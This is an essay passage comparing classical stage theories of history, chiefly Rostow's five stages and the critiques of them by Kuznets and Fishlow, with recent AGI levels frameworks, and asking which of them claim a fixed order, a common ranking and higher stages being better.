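# Stage theories of history and the case for and against levels of AGI

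## What stage theories of society claim

A stage theory of history holds that societies or economies pass through the same stages in the same order. European and American writers produced the best-known ones between about 1750 and 1880, as they tried to fit reports of distant peoples and the history of Europe into a single account. Walt Whitman Rostow, an American economic historian, revived the approach in 1960 with a theory of economic growth that governments took seriously. Most scholars have since given up the strong versions.

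Since 2023, AI researchers and companies have published levels frameworks, which sort AI systems into ranked classes by capability, generality or autonomy, much as stage theories rank societies. Many lead up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Some companies and lawmakers also attach duties to a system's level. Whether these frameworks share the faults of stage theories depends on what stage theorists claimed, which was usually several things at once.

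### The classical theories

Adam Smith, lecturing in Glasgow in the early 1760s, sorted societies by how people get their living. The economist Michal Kejak, in the encyclopedia entry *Stages of Economic Growth*, traces the search for general stages back to Smith's four: hunters, shepherds, feudal farmers and commercial society. The French administrator Turgot had sketched much the same sequence around 1750, with towns and trade growing out of the farmers' surplus. Smith argued that hunting feeds few people, so a growing population turns to herding and later to crops, and that each new kind of property (herds, then land, then traded goods) requires more law and government.

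Auguste Comte, writing in France from the 1820s to the 1840s, ranked ways of explaining the world in three stages. In the theological stage, people attribute events to gods. In the metaphysical stage, they attribute them to abstract forces, and in the positive stage they look for laws through observation. Comte applied this sequence to each science separately. He held that astronomy had reached the positive stage early and that the study of society would reach it last.

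The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan came closest to giving a checklist for each stage. His *Ancient Society* (1877) describes a progression from savagery through barbarism to civilization, and divides the first two into lower, middle and upper grades. Most grades began with an invention. Upper savagery began with the bow and arrow, lower barbarism with pottery, upper barbarism with iron smelting, and civilization with a phonetic alphabet.

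Karl Marx listed Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois "modes of production", meaning a society's tools and skills together with its property relations. He argued that societies change when their tools and skills outgrow their property relations, and he expected communism to follow capitalism. Whether he thought every society would follow this sequence is less clear than textbooks suggest. In the first edition of *Capital* he wrote that the more industrial country shows the less developed one its own future. In the French edition of 1872–75 he limited the remark to countries that follow it on the industrial path, which leaves open the possibility that others could develop differently.

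### Rostow's five stages

Rostow meant *The Stages of Economic Growth: A Non-Communist Manifesto* (1960) as a rival to Marx. He placed every society in one of five categories.

A traditional society works with pre-Newtonian science and technology. It can change considerably, by farming new land or digging irrigation works, but its output per head is limited because nobody regularly applies science to production. This category includes dynastic China, the ancient Mediterranean and medieval Europe, and Rostow conceded that to group them together is to say "very little indeed". In the second stage, the preconditions for take-off, a society builds transport, raises farm output and forms an effective national state. Britain did this largely from within. Elsewhere, a stronger foreign power usually set off the change by intruding, which convinced local elites that they had to modernize.

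The take-off is the theory's central stage. Over about two decades, modern techniques take hold in a few fast-growing industries and growth becomes the economy's normal condition. The drive to maturity follows, lasting about forty years, as modern technology spreads over most of the economy. The last stage, the age of high mass-consumption, begins when the leading industries shift to consumer durables and services. Rostow tentatively dated the American turning point to Henry Ford's moving assembly line of 1913–14.

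Rostow's theory can look much like a measuring instrument. Gigler (2025) turned it into a list of criteria, several of them numerical, in *Application of W. W. Rostow's Stages of Growth Theory to Economic Development*, a Vienna master's thesis on Japan and South Korea.

| Stage | Investment, share of national income | Workforce in agriculture | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional society | no figure | no figure | no figure |
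| Preconditions for take-off | rising to about 5% | around 75% | no figure |
| Take-off | more than 10% | around 40% by the end | around 20 years |
| Drive to maturity | 10–20% | around 20% by maturity | around 40 years |
| High mass-consumption | no figure | less than 20% | no figure |

The theory became famous for its investment figures. In a 1956 article, Rostow set three conditions that together define a take-off: productive investment rises from about 5% of national income or less to over 10%, at least one substantial manufacturing sector grows fast, and political and social institutions spread the growth to the rest of the economy. He stated the investment condition more loosely in the summary chapter of his book, where the rate "may rise from, say, 5%" to 10% or more, and he immediately named exceptions. In Canada before the 1890s and Argentina before 1914, heavy spending on infrastructure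 had raised investment above 5% before any take-off.

A rule of thumb from the growth models of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, which most economists of the 1950s knew, makes the 5% and 10% investment rates plausible. If an economy needs *k* units of new capital for each extra unit of yearly output, and invests a share *s* of its income, its output grows at *s*/*k* a year. With *k* at 3.5, investing 5% gives growth of about 1.4%, which barely keeps pace with a population growing at 1 to 1.5%. Investing 10% gives about 2.9%, and income per head starts to rise.

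### Order, comparability and value

A theory like this contains three claims. The order claim is that the stages follow one fixed sequence and none can be skipped. The comparability claim is that all cases can be ranked on one common scale. The value claim, often unstated, is that a later stage is better or is the proper goal. None of these claims entails another, and Rostow's text contains most of the examples needed to show this.

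The first claim is comparability. Rostow opens by saying that all societies lie within one of five categories, which gives each society a place but leaves open how it got there. School grades similarly rank every pupil without requiring anyone to earn a C before a B.

Stage theories use an ordinal scale, which ranks cases without measuring how far apart they are. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is the standard example. A mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number, but diamond, at 10, is several times harder than corundum, at 9, while corundum is much closer to topaz, at 8. Any renumbering that keeps the order carries the same information, so sums and averages of ranks are meaningless, and so is the claim that an economy in stage four is twice as far along as one in stage two.

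Even this modest kind of scale requires that any two cases can be ranked, with ties allowed, and that the rankings are consistent, so that if A stands above B and B above C, A stands above C. A single measured attribute meets these requirements automatically. With several attributes, they become an assumption about the world. If one country leads in technology and another in income, the two can't be ranked against each other until someone shows that the attributes move together or decides which one counts.

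Rostow recognized this problem. In an article published a year before the book and under the same main title, Rostow (1959) wrote that technologically mature societies can be rich or poor, and put the Britain of 1850 among the poorer ones. In a retrospect from the 1980s, *Development: The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period*, he argued for measuring modernization by how much of the available technology an economy has absorbed. He complained that ranking by income per head puts India and China in a class with Mali and Haiti and equates Libya with France. The choice of measure changes how countries rank but not the sequence of stages.

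So order can hold where comparability is in trouble. The United States counts as mature by 1900 in the 1959 article, yet it contained the South, whose take-off Rostow dated to the 1930s. Each region may have gone through the stages in perfect sequence while the nation as a whole had no single stage to be in. (Comte's scheme has the same feature, since a society can be positive in astronomy and theological in politics.)

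Rostow also describes the reverse case, countries that can be placed on the scale but never went through its first stage. He borrowed from the political scientist Louis Hartz the idea that the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were "born free" of traditional society, because their settlers mostly came from a Britain already well into the preconditions stage or beyond. *The Take-Off*, the book's fourth chapter, likewise describes two different routes. Most societies first had to overhaul their politics, social structure and values. In a few, such as the northern United States and Australia, good land had made people comfortable enough to put off industry.

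Rostow is probably best read as claiming a fairly firm sequence of stages up to maturity and a choice after it. Gigler gives the usual, stronger reading, that he believed all nations pass through the five stages. But Rostow himself wrote that his view of human motives "does not yield rigid, inevitable stages of history", and that a mature economy could turn in any of three directions: welfare and security, mass consumption, or power abroad. On this reading, mass consumption, the fifth stage, is only one of the options open to a mature economy, although the list of five presents it as the endpoint.

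The value claim is separable from both. Rostow wrote approvingly of the "blessings and choices" that compound interest opens up, but he also called the joys of mass consumption "not unequivocal" and wondered whether spiritual stagnation lay beyond it. Others have accepted a sequence but disliked where it led. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in 1755 that metalworking and farming had civilized people and ruined humanity. More recently, *Rostow's Stages of Growth Needs Sixth Stage*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, keeps Rostow's five stages and adds a sixth that is worse than the fifth, "Bloated Decline", with Britain, Canada and Australia as its cases.

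### Four uses of one scheme

People also do different things with a stage scheme, and each use needs more support than the one before.

A stage theory assumes least when it is used only to describe. In the Spectator's *Wars* (1960), a review of Rostow's book, the reviewer would have accepted the stages as a "convenient framework" for a short economic history of the modern world, but objected to the claim to have built a system that could supplant Marxism. Much of the appeal of stage theories comes from this descriptive use. The term "take-off" lets a reader make a fair guess at a country's investment rate, railways, farm workforce and politics, provided that these tend to change together. Kejak cites the historian Barry Supple's observation that even Rostow's critics use his vocabulary.

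Rostow also wanted to explain the stages, which he insisted were "not merely descriptive". In his account, a new industry grows fast while its technology is young and demand for its product is strong, and then it slows. An economy therefore keeps growing only if new leading industries take over from the old ones. In Britain cotton textiles came first, and in most countries railways gave way to steel, chemicals and electricity, and later to cars. Rising incomes change what people want to buy, which helps determine which industries lead next. He attributed the stages to this succession of leading industries. The explanation is causal, though Rostow gave it in prose and never as a formal model.

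A stage theory can also predict dates. Rostow put about sixty years between the start of take-off and maturity, and his rough dates fit: Germany from about 1850 to 1910, Japan from about 1875 to 1940, and Russia from about 1890 to 1950. In 1959 he called this regularity an "oddity" that he could not yet explain. By 1960 he suggested that compound interest and three generations of life under steady growth might explain it, and he warned against dogmatism over the exact interval. He also dated the take-offs of India and China to the 1950s, so the same interval would bring them to maturity in the 2010s. Almost no other theory could have given a planner in 1960 this sort of forecast.

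The prescriptive claim is about what a latecomer should do next, so its appeal to governments is obvious. Kejak finds only one policy rule derived from the stages: a take-off requires a large increase in investment. Rostow drew more from them. He held that donors should fit aid to each country's position and capacity to absorb technology, and that countries past take-off would eventually stop needing cheap loans. He brought his ideas with him when he served in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations.

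Using a stage theory to prescribe policy is riskier than using it to describe history, because a feature that reliably marks a stage may not help a society reach it. A high investment rate could cause rapid growth, or it could result from rapid growth as new industries earn and reinvest profits. Rostow called the 10% definition of take-off "essentially tautological" in 1959, and later said that the rise in investment was at least as much a result of earlier growth as a cause of it. If he was right, a government could raise investment above 10% and still not get a take-off.

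### What could test the claims

Case histories bear most directly on the claim that stages come in a fixed order. A historian dates each stage in one country and checks whether any were skipped, reversed or overlapped. One clear exception refutes a law about all societies, but testing a claim about the usual path requires counting many cases. Both tests need a way to identify each stage without relying on the next one. The name "preconditions for take-off" is awkward because it refers to the next stage. If people recognize the preconditions only after a take-off has followed, the two can never appear in the wrong order, and the claim is true by definition.

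Comparability is naturally tested with statistics. Researchers record many features of many societies and check whether the features rise together closely enough for one number to summarize them all. A survey taken at a single date cannot settle the order claim, however closely the features rise together. Ranking fifty countries from poor to rich in 1960 does not show any one country's past or future.

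Data can only partly settle the claim that later stages are better. Records can show that people in industrial societies live longer or work different hours, but whether their stage is better depends on which goods one counts. An analyst can identify the standard behind the ranking, state it openly, and check whether the ranking holds under another reasonable standard.

Investigators can compare the dates the theory predicted with what happened, and can check whether the governments that raised investment because of the theory got the growth it predicted.

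## What the AGI levels frameworks claim

The best-known levels frameworks differ in which of the three claims (order, comparability and value) they make. One of them, a company's internal list that outsiders know from news reports, looks the most like a stage theory.

### Google DeepMind's grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their framework in November 2023 in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They compared nine existing ideas of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and settled on six principles for a useful definition.

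The first principle is to define AGI by what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so neither consciousness nor humanlike thought is required. The second is to count both performance and generality. The third is to use cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, and to treat physical tasks as optional. The fourth is to count potential, so a system that could do the work qualifies even if nobody has deployed it. The fifth is to test systems on tasks that people value in real life, even when these are harder to score than standard benchmarks. The last is to define a path with several levels instead of a single endpoint, an idea taken from the levels of driving automation.

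The resulting grid has one column for narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its rows are levels of performance relative to people.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | no AI involved | calculator software | people doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
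| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the game players Deep Blue and AlphaGo | none |
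| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group changes from task to task. For English writing, the group is people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall, and recommended that developers publish each model's full mix of levels.

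The order of the rows is fixed only by definition. A system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults also outperforms 50% of them, so every Expert system meets the Competent standard, and no evidence could show otherwise. A developer could still release an Expert system without first building one that was only Competent. Rostow's sequence was a claim about the world that evidence could have contradicted, for example by showing that high investment came after rapid growth.

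The order in which AI systems acquire skills is a real question, and Morris and colleagues leave it open. They warn that this order may matter for safety, and that acquiring strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. The warning makes sense only if the order can vary. They add that progress between levels may be uneven and might speed up once a system can learn new skills.

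Their separate scale of autonomy comes closer to an order claim. It has six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. For each, they predicted which capability level would "unlock" it, or make its successful use possible or likely. Using AI as a consultant, for example to summarize documents on request, would probably require Emerging AGI or an Expert narrow system. Fully autonomous agents would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. These forecasts could turn out to be wrong. But Morris and colleagues also wrote that capability doesn't settle how much autonomy people should grant, and that "No AI" will remain the right choice in some settings, such as teaching a new driver.

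Comparing systems is a bigger difficulty. The grid gives only a partial ranking because it has no rule for comparing AlphaFold, in the top row of the narrow column, with the 2023 chatbots, near the bottom of the general column. Every system in the general column gets a level, but the rule for assigning it is incomplete. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%.

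That missing number can decide which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose system A reaches the 50th percentile on 95% of the tasks but no higher on any task, while system B reaches the 99th percentile on 85% of them and only the Emerging standard on the rest. If a level requires meeting its standard on 90% of the tasks, A is Competent and B is Emerging. If it requires only 80%, A is still Competent but B is Exceptional.

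Morris and colleagues make only a faint claim that higher levels are better. Their title includes the word "progress", and their introduction describes human-level intelligence as a guiding goal for many in the field, but this only describes what others want. They also associate higher levels with new dangers, with job losses at Expert AGI and most of the concerns about existential risk at Exceptional AGI and beyond. They expect some other risks to shrink at higher levels, such as a system carrying out a task incorrectly. They proposed linking the levels to the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic, another AI company, had just introduced to match safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

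The charge of repeating stage theory therefore fits the 2023 text poorly, though it fits some readings of that text better. A 2026 Google DeepMind framework, with Morris among its authors, described the earlier levels as "a series of important stages on the path toward general intelligence". Other readings drop one of the grid's dimensions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues put current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI. The grid does list leading language models as Competent for a subset of tasks, but it also lists them as Emerging AGI.

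### OpenAI's ladder

In July 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showed its employees a list of five levels. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* describes them from an account by a company spokesperson:

1. Chatbots hold a conversation in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf.
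4. Innovators come up with new innovations.
5. Organizations do the work of an organization.

Executives told the staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2.

These levels describe different kinds of ability, so their definitions can't determine their order. A system might meet the standard for level 4 by inventing a useful drug molecule, yet miss level 3 because it can't work unattended for an afternoon. By numbering the levels and placing itself on them, OpenAI implied that this wouldn't happen, or wouldn't matter much. The order is therefore an empirical claim, and the record of which capabilities came first can contradict it.

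The list can be read more generously as a plan. A company may number the things it intends to build without a theory of how technology must develop, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI considered the levels a work in progress and might adjust them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. But OpenAI also meant the levels to track its progress, and tracking progress this way depends on their order. If agents can arrive after innovators, knowing that a company has reached level 2 reveals little about how much it has left to do.

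The list also makes the comparability claim, since it gives one number where Morris and colleagues give a position in a grid. The definitions are loose enough that people could disagree about the number. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes an OpenAI document that defines level 2 as "human-level problem-solving", with no mention of a doctorate, and level 4 as AI that can "aid in invention". An engineer who used a 2024 chatbot to brainstorm could have said that it aided in invention. Axios suspected that the companies were replacing one vague term with another, because "reasoning" may be as hard to define as AGI.

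OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so its scale of progress towards AGI also carries a value claim, that the top is where the company wants to go. Oddly, the scale doesn't mark which level counts as AGI, an omission Goldman (2024) raised in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", a standard that AI could plausibly meet at level 3, 4 or 5. Level 5, doing the work of a whole organization, may lie well past human level, since no one person can do that much.

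### Profiles instead of levels

Later frameworks mostly give up the single ladder and measure several abilities separately. They differ in whether they add the results up again.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds scores for separate abilities into a single AGI score. It sets the threshold for AGI at the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains, including reasoning, mathematics, memory storage, vision and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from the correlations among many kinds of test. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the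 ability to keep learning from experience.

A total like this requires stronger assumptions than a ranking does, because adding points across domains treats a point of speed as worth as much as a point of memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that a system with 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points towards general intelligence, although it can't retain anything new between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this, writing that the total "could be misleading", that other weights would be reasonable, and that a system could score 90% overall and still suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing the profile along with the score.

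The weights can change which of two systems ranks higher only when each system leads in at least one domain. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it ranks at least as high under any weights, though the size of its lead, 30 points, depends on them. A model with excellent memory and poor mathematics might rank above or below GPT-5 depending on the weights, and no measurement can determine what those should be. The ranking of countries similarly depended on the choice of measure when Rostow ranked them by absorbed technology and others ranked them by income.

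Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that kinds of AI must arrive in a fixed order, and they come close to denying it. They list several strategically important kinds, including systems that could engineer a pandemic, run cyberattacks on infrastructure, or do AI research without human help, and write that some of these "can arrive before or after AGI". A government that waited for a score of 100% before preparing for AI-designed pathogens would therefore be misusing the score. They also keep economic value out of the definition, noting that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. However, the score has a built-in endpoint, and they describe the distance to it as a remaining gap.

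Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, go further in separating properties, grading AI agents (systems that pursue goals with limited outside control) on four of them. Autonomy ranges from total dependence on a person's instructions to working without any oversight. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, and goal complexity is how elaborate a task it can plan and carry out. Generality, the fourth, also has degrees, whereas the 2023 grid had only two columns for it.

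The result is an "agentic profile" with no overall rank. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up profiles for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car. A self-driving car can have a great deal of autonomy and very little generality, and the profile records the two separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that the same underlying model can have quite different profiles depending on the tools and access people give it. Morris and colleagues wanted to rate a system's potential separately from its deployment, but efficacy, at least, can't be rated that way.

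Even here, the efficacy grades involve a small comparability claim. They combine how much an agent can affect its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reached through human intermediaries, or physical. An agent with comprehensive control of a simulation gets the same grade, E.3, as one with constrained powers in the physical world. Equating the two is a judgment, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge by calling the grades heuristics and suggesting that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

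They also reject the value claim outright for autonomy. They write that full autonomy, the highest level on this scale, is "not a desirable goal" because the person in charge loses control. They make an exception only for systems that are contained, reliably aligned with human aims and limited in capability.

Google DeepMind's second framework also uses profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones. Evaluators would give an AI system a wide range of tasks new to it, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people, and report the percentage of people the system outperformed on each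 faculty.

The framework has no total score and no levels. Burnell and colleagues describe a few notable profiles, such as a system above the human median in all ten faculties, or one at the 99th percentile in all ten. Those two can be ranked without weights, for the same reason that GPT-5 and GPT-4 can. Most pairs of uneven profiles can't be ranked this way, and the framework includes no method for ranking them. Within each faculty, someone has to combine many task results into one score, and Burnell and colleagues note that there are several ways to do it. They illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems, so the paper offers no evidence yet about real ones. They make their value claim mainly through their choice of words, writing that matching all human cognitive abilities would be "a historic moment and a philosophical milestone" and would open the way to personal tutors and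 new scientific tools.

### Which people, and which claims

Most of these frameworks measure AI systems against people, but not against the same group of people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the objection that "human-level" has no definite meaning, because people vary enormously and nobody has settled which tasks count or how to combine them. This is a strong objection to the phrase on its own. Naming a reference group can answer it, but the results then hold only for that group. A system that programs as well as the median programmer is Competent at programming on the 2023 grid, but it would rank near the top of a representative sample of adults, most of whom can't program. The framework from Hendrycks and colleagues complicates the comparison further, because a score of 100% requires mastery in every domain tested, which is more than a college degree implies, and the example questions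 are specific to English and to particular cultures.

| Framework | What it grades | Reference group | Order claim | Comparability claim | Value claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | performance and generality, with a separate autonomy scale | adults who have the relevant skill | by definition only, apart from forecasts about autonomy | yes among general systems, but the rule is unfinished | faint, with risks at higher levels |
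| OpenAI's five levels | one list of five different abilities | a person with a doctorate (level 2), an organization (level 5) | yes, implied by the numbering | yes | yes, implied by the company's mission |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ten cognitive domains, added into one score | a well-educated adult | no | yes for the total, with a warning | faint, as 100% is the endpoint |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | none | no | only within each property | no, and full autonomy is usually undesirable |
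| Burnell and colleagues | ten cognitive faculties, with no total | adults with at least upper secondary education | no | only within each faculty | implied, as AGI is a milestone |

Only OpenAI's list makes all three claims, and it makes them implicitly. Comparability is the most common claim, so statistical evidence about whether AI abilities rise together is relevant to more of these frameworks than evidence about sequence is.

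### Who may change the levels

AI changes quickly enough that any of these scales will need revision. Burnell and colleagues call their scale a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit it. But a scale that people revise casually can lose its meaning, because level 3 may not mean the same thing this year as it did last year.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses design science, a research method for building and assessing practical tools, to develop a checklist for judging whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute about a particular system. The five criteria are whether independent people can turn the definition into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it takes an explicit position on autonomy, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether the rule keeps its meaning over time.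 A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a given verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the rule.

Levels of AGI received the top rating for breadth and for its position on autonomy, and middling ratings on the other three criteria. It fell short on testability because Morris and colleagues describe a benchmark that should be built but don't supply it, and on stability because there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. The audit found no certifier other than the authors and no route of appeal. Morris and colleagues ask for a "living benchmark" with an agreed way of adding tasks, but they leave the design of that process to others.

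Morris and colleagues revised their framework informally when they renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and explained the change in a footnote. The renaming did little harm because the 99th-percentile standard stayed the same, although Aguilera Briones was still using "virtuoso" in 2026. If they had changed the percentile the same way, two people could have cited the same level but meant different abilities.

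An open procedure for revising a test helps only up to a point. ARC-AGI is a set of abstract puzzles based on François Chollet's idea that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Its designers replaced the first version with a harder one and publicly explained why. Aguilera Briones credits the process but still gives ARC-AGI a middling mark for stability, because scores on the two versions can't be directly compared. A good procedure would have to keep old results meaningful as well as announce new rules.

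These differences matter more when a definition has consequences. Aguilera Briones describes the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, in which some of Microsoft's rights were to last until OpenAI reached AGI. According to public reports, the 2019 terms let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that it had. In April 2026 they amended the deal again, so the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The companies could renegotiate because both had signed the contract, but a government or customer relying on OpenAI's definition would not have had that option.

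The ratings deserve some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether other raters would agree. Any reader of the 2023 paper can confirm that the revision procedure is missing without relying on the ratings.

The documents can't establish how people use the levels. Morris and colleagues hoped to give policymakers clear criteria, and OpenAI planned to show its list to investors, but these intentions don't show what policymakers or investors did next. An official might treat Emerging AGI as a sign that Competent AGI is due soon, adding a forecast that the grid doesn't contain. An OpenAI manager might have ignored the numbering and funded work on levels 3 and 4 at once. Finding out would require budgets, contracts and regulations in which a level affected a decision.

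## Economic histories that broke the sequence

Rostow had given dates and an investment rate for take-off, so other economists could check the idea against the records. The International Economic Association held a conference on it in Konstanz, Germany, in 1960. *The Economics of Take-Off into Sustained Growth* (Rostow, 1963) contains the conference papers, including studies of the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan. The most damaging paper was by Simon Kuznets, a Harvard economist who had spent much of his career estimating what countries produced each year and how they divided it between consumption and investment.

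### Investment in the take-off decades

Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, regretted that Rostow never spelled out what separates modern growth from older kinds. His own list of distinguishing features included a sustained rise in output per head, usually alongside a growing population, and a shift of workers into industry and cities. It also included a rising share of investment, but he saw this as a feature of the whole modern era rather than of particular decades.

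*An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development* (Deaver, 1970) includes a survey of the debate that lists Kuznets's conditions for any theory of stages. Each stage must have testable features, in a combination that no other stage shares. The theorist must also explain how each stage grows out of the one before it and leads to the next, and say which countries the theory covers.

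The take-off was hard to distinguish from the stages before and after it. Kuznets pointed out that much of what Rostow placed in the take-off had already happened during the preconditions. The clearest remaining sign of a take-off was the jump in investment from about 5% to 10% of national income. Kuznets had figures for seven of the thirteen countries whose take-offs Rostow had dated, and Deaver compares those figures with Rostow's dates.

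| Country | Rostow's take-off | Net investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 4% in 1700–40, 5.5% in 1740–70 and 6.5% in 1770–1800 (England and Wales); 10% only in the 1860s (United Kingdom) |
| United States | 1843–60 | no figures before 1869 |
| Germany | 1850–73 | 8.4% in 1851–60, 11.6% by 1871–80 |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | about 5.5% in the 1860s, 10% only in the 1930s |
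| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96, 10% only after the Second World War |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | rose much as Rostow expected |
| Argentina | from 1935 | well above 10% for most of 1900–30, below 10% in the Depression and the war, 11.5% in 1945–54 |

Only Canada clearly fits Rostow's pattern. Britain took about a century to make the change that Rostow had placed within twenty years. Germany's investment rate rose by less than two-fifths and was already too high at the start. In Argentina, high investment came decades before the take-off. Rostow had attributed the early Argentine figures to infrastructure spending, but if a country can invest more than 10% of its income for most of thirty years without taking off, the investment rate is a poor sign of the stage.

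These estimates are rough. The Swedish ones assume that net investment was 60% of the gross figure, and outside England the records start too late to show how low investment was before the take-off. Kuznets called the evidence "not conclusive", but he found no sign of the sudden doubling, and the British and Swedish estimates would have to be badly wrong for one to have occurred there.

Other historians had trouble separating take-off from the stages before and after it. H. J. Habakkuk, whose review Deaver summarizes, noted that the main improvements in English transport and farming came during the period of faster growth, although Rostow had treated them as preconditions for it. In Russia, the relevant changes in farming came late in the decade after take-off had begun. J. H. van Stuijvenberg found no essential difference between take-off and the drive to maturity.

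Kuznets's later work also weakened the case for raising investment, the policy rule that governments took from Rostow. Fogel, Fogel and colleagues (2013), in *The Use of National Income Accounting to Study Comparative Economic Growth*, report that Kuznets found only a loose link between how much countries saved and how fast they grew. He concluded that how intensively a country used its capital mattered more than how much it accumulated.

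### Fishlow's two take-offs

Albert Fishlow, an economic historian then at Berkeley, criticized the theory's logic in *Empty Economic Stages?* (1965), which Deaver also summarizes. He argued that Rostow had two theories of take-off and never connected them. In one, a new industry such as the railways grows fast, and its orders make its suppliers grow too. This assumes that money and workers are available and only demand is lacking. In the other, which rests on the Harrod-Domar arithmetic, savings are lacking, and growth begins when people save more. The two shortages call for different remedies, but Rostow didn't say when each theory applies.

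Fishlow also found the order wrong in one of Rostow's main examples. Rostow had credited the railways with helping to create an American machinery industry before 1860. Fishlow replied that machinery firms already existed to serve textile mills and steamboats, and that nearly all the locomotive builders grew out of them. When American pig-iron output first grew rapidly, in the 1840s, an insignificant share of it went into rails, and locomotives needed little coal because they burned wood. He thought the railways of the 1850s mattered mainly because they encouraged farming to expand, though their repair shops did spread engineering skills. This evidence weakens Rostow's account of causes more than it weakens his dating.

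His complaint about Rostow's choice of cases is harder to answer. Rostow's sequence leaves out economies that began the transition and then stalled, as several in Latin America had. A historian who studies only countries that completed the transition will find that all of them took whatever steps he considers necessary. In *Walt W. Rostow*, an otherwise admiring obituary, Gutiérrez (2003) adds that Argentina might be slipping back to earlier stages, which Rostow's scheme doesn't allow.

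In a retrospective written in the 1980s, Walt Whitman Rostow answered Fishlow that the two theories described one process, in which the leading industries and the economy's total income and investment speed each other up. He partly blamed himself for not stressing this from the start, and partly blamed the economists of the 1950s, who were used to treating investment as an independent cause.

The reply largely answers the charge that Rostow has two theories. It also weakens the objection based on Kuznets's figures, because investment that results from growth can come late. But it means Rostow can no longer use a jump in investment to identify a take-off. Dating one then depends on a historian's judgment about which industries were leading and when they began to transform the rest of the economy.

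### Substitutes for what was missing

Kuznets and Fishlow showed that Rostow's sequence was blurred. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron explained why later countries might take a different path altogether. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he called it a "half-truth" that advanced countries show backward ones the road ahead. Germany did follow England in a broad sense, but he argued that a country tends to develop differently because it starts late.

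In *Economic Backwardness*, St John (2024) lists capital, a wage-earning workforce, and entrepreneurs among the supposed prerequisites that Britain had in the eighteenth century and later countries lacked. If these were prerequisites, a country without them would have to build them up, as Britain had, before it could industrialize.

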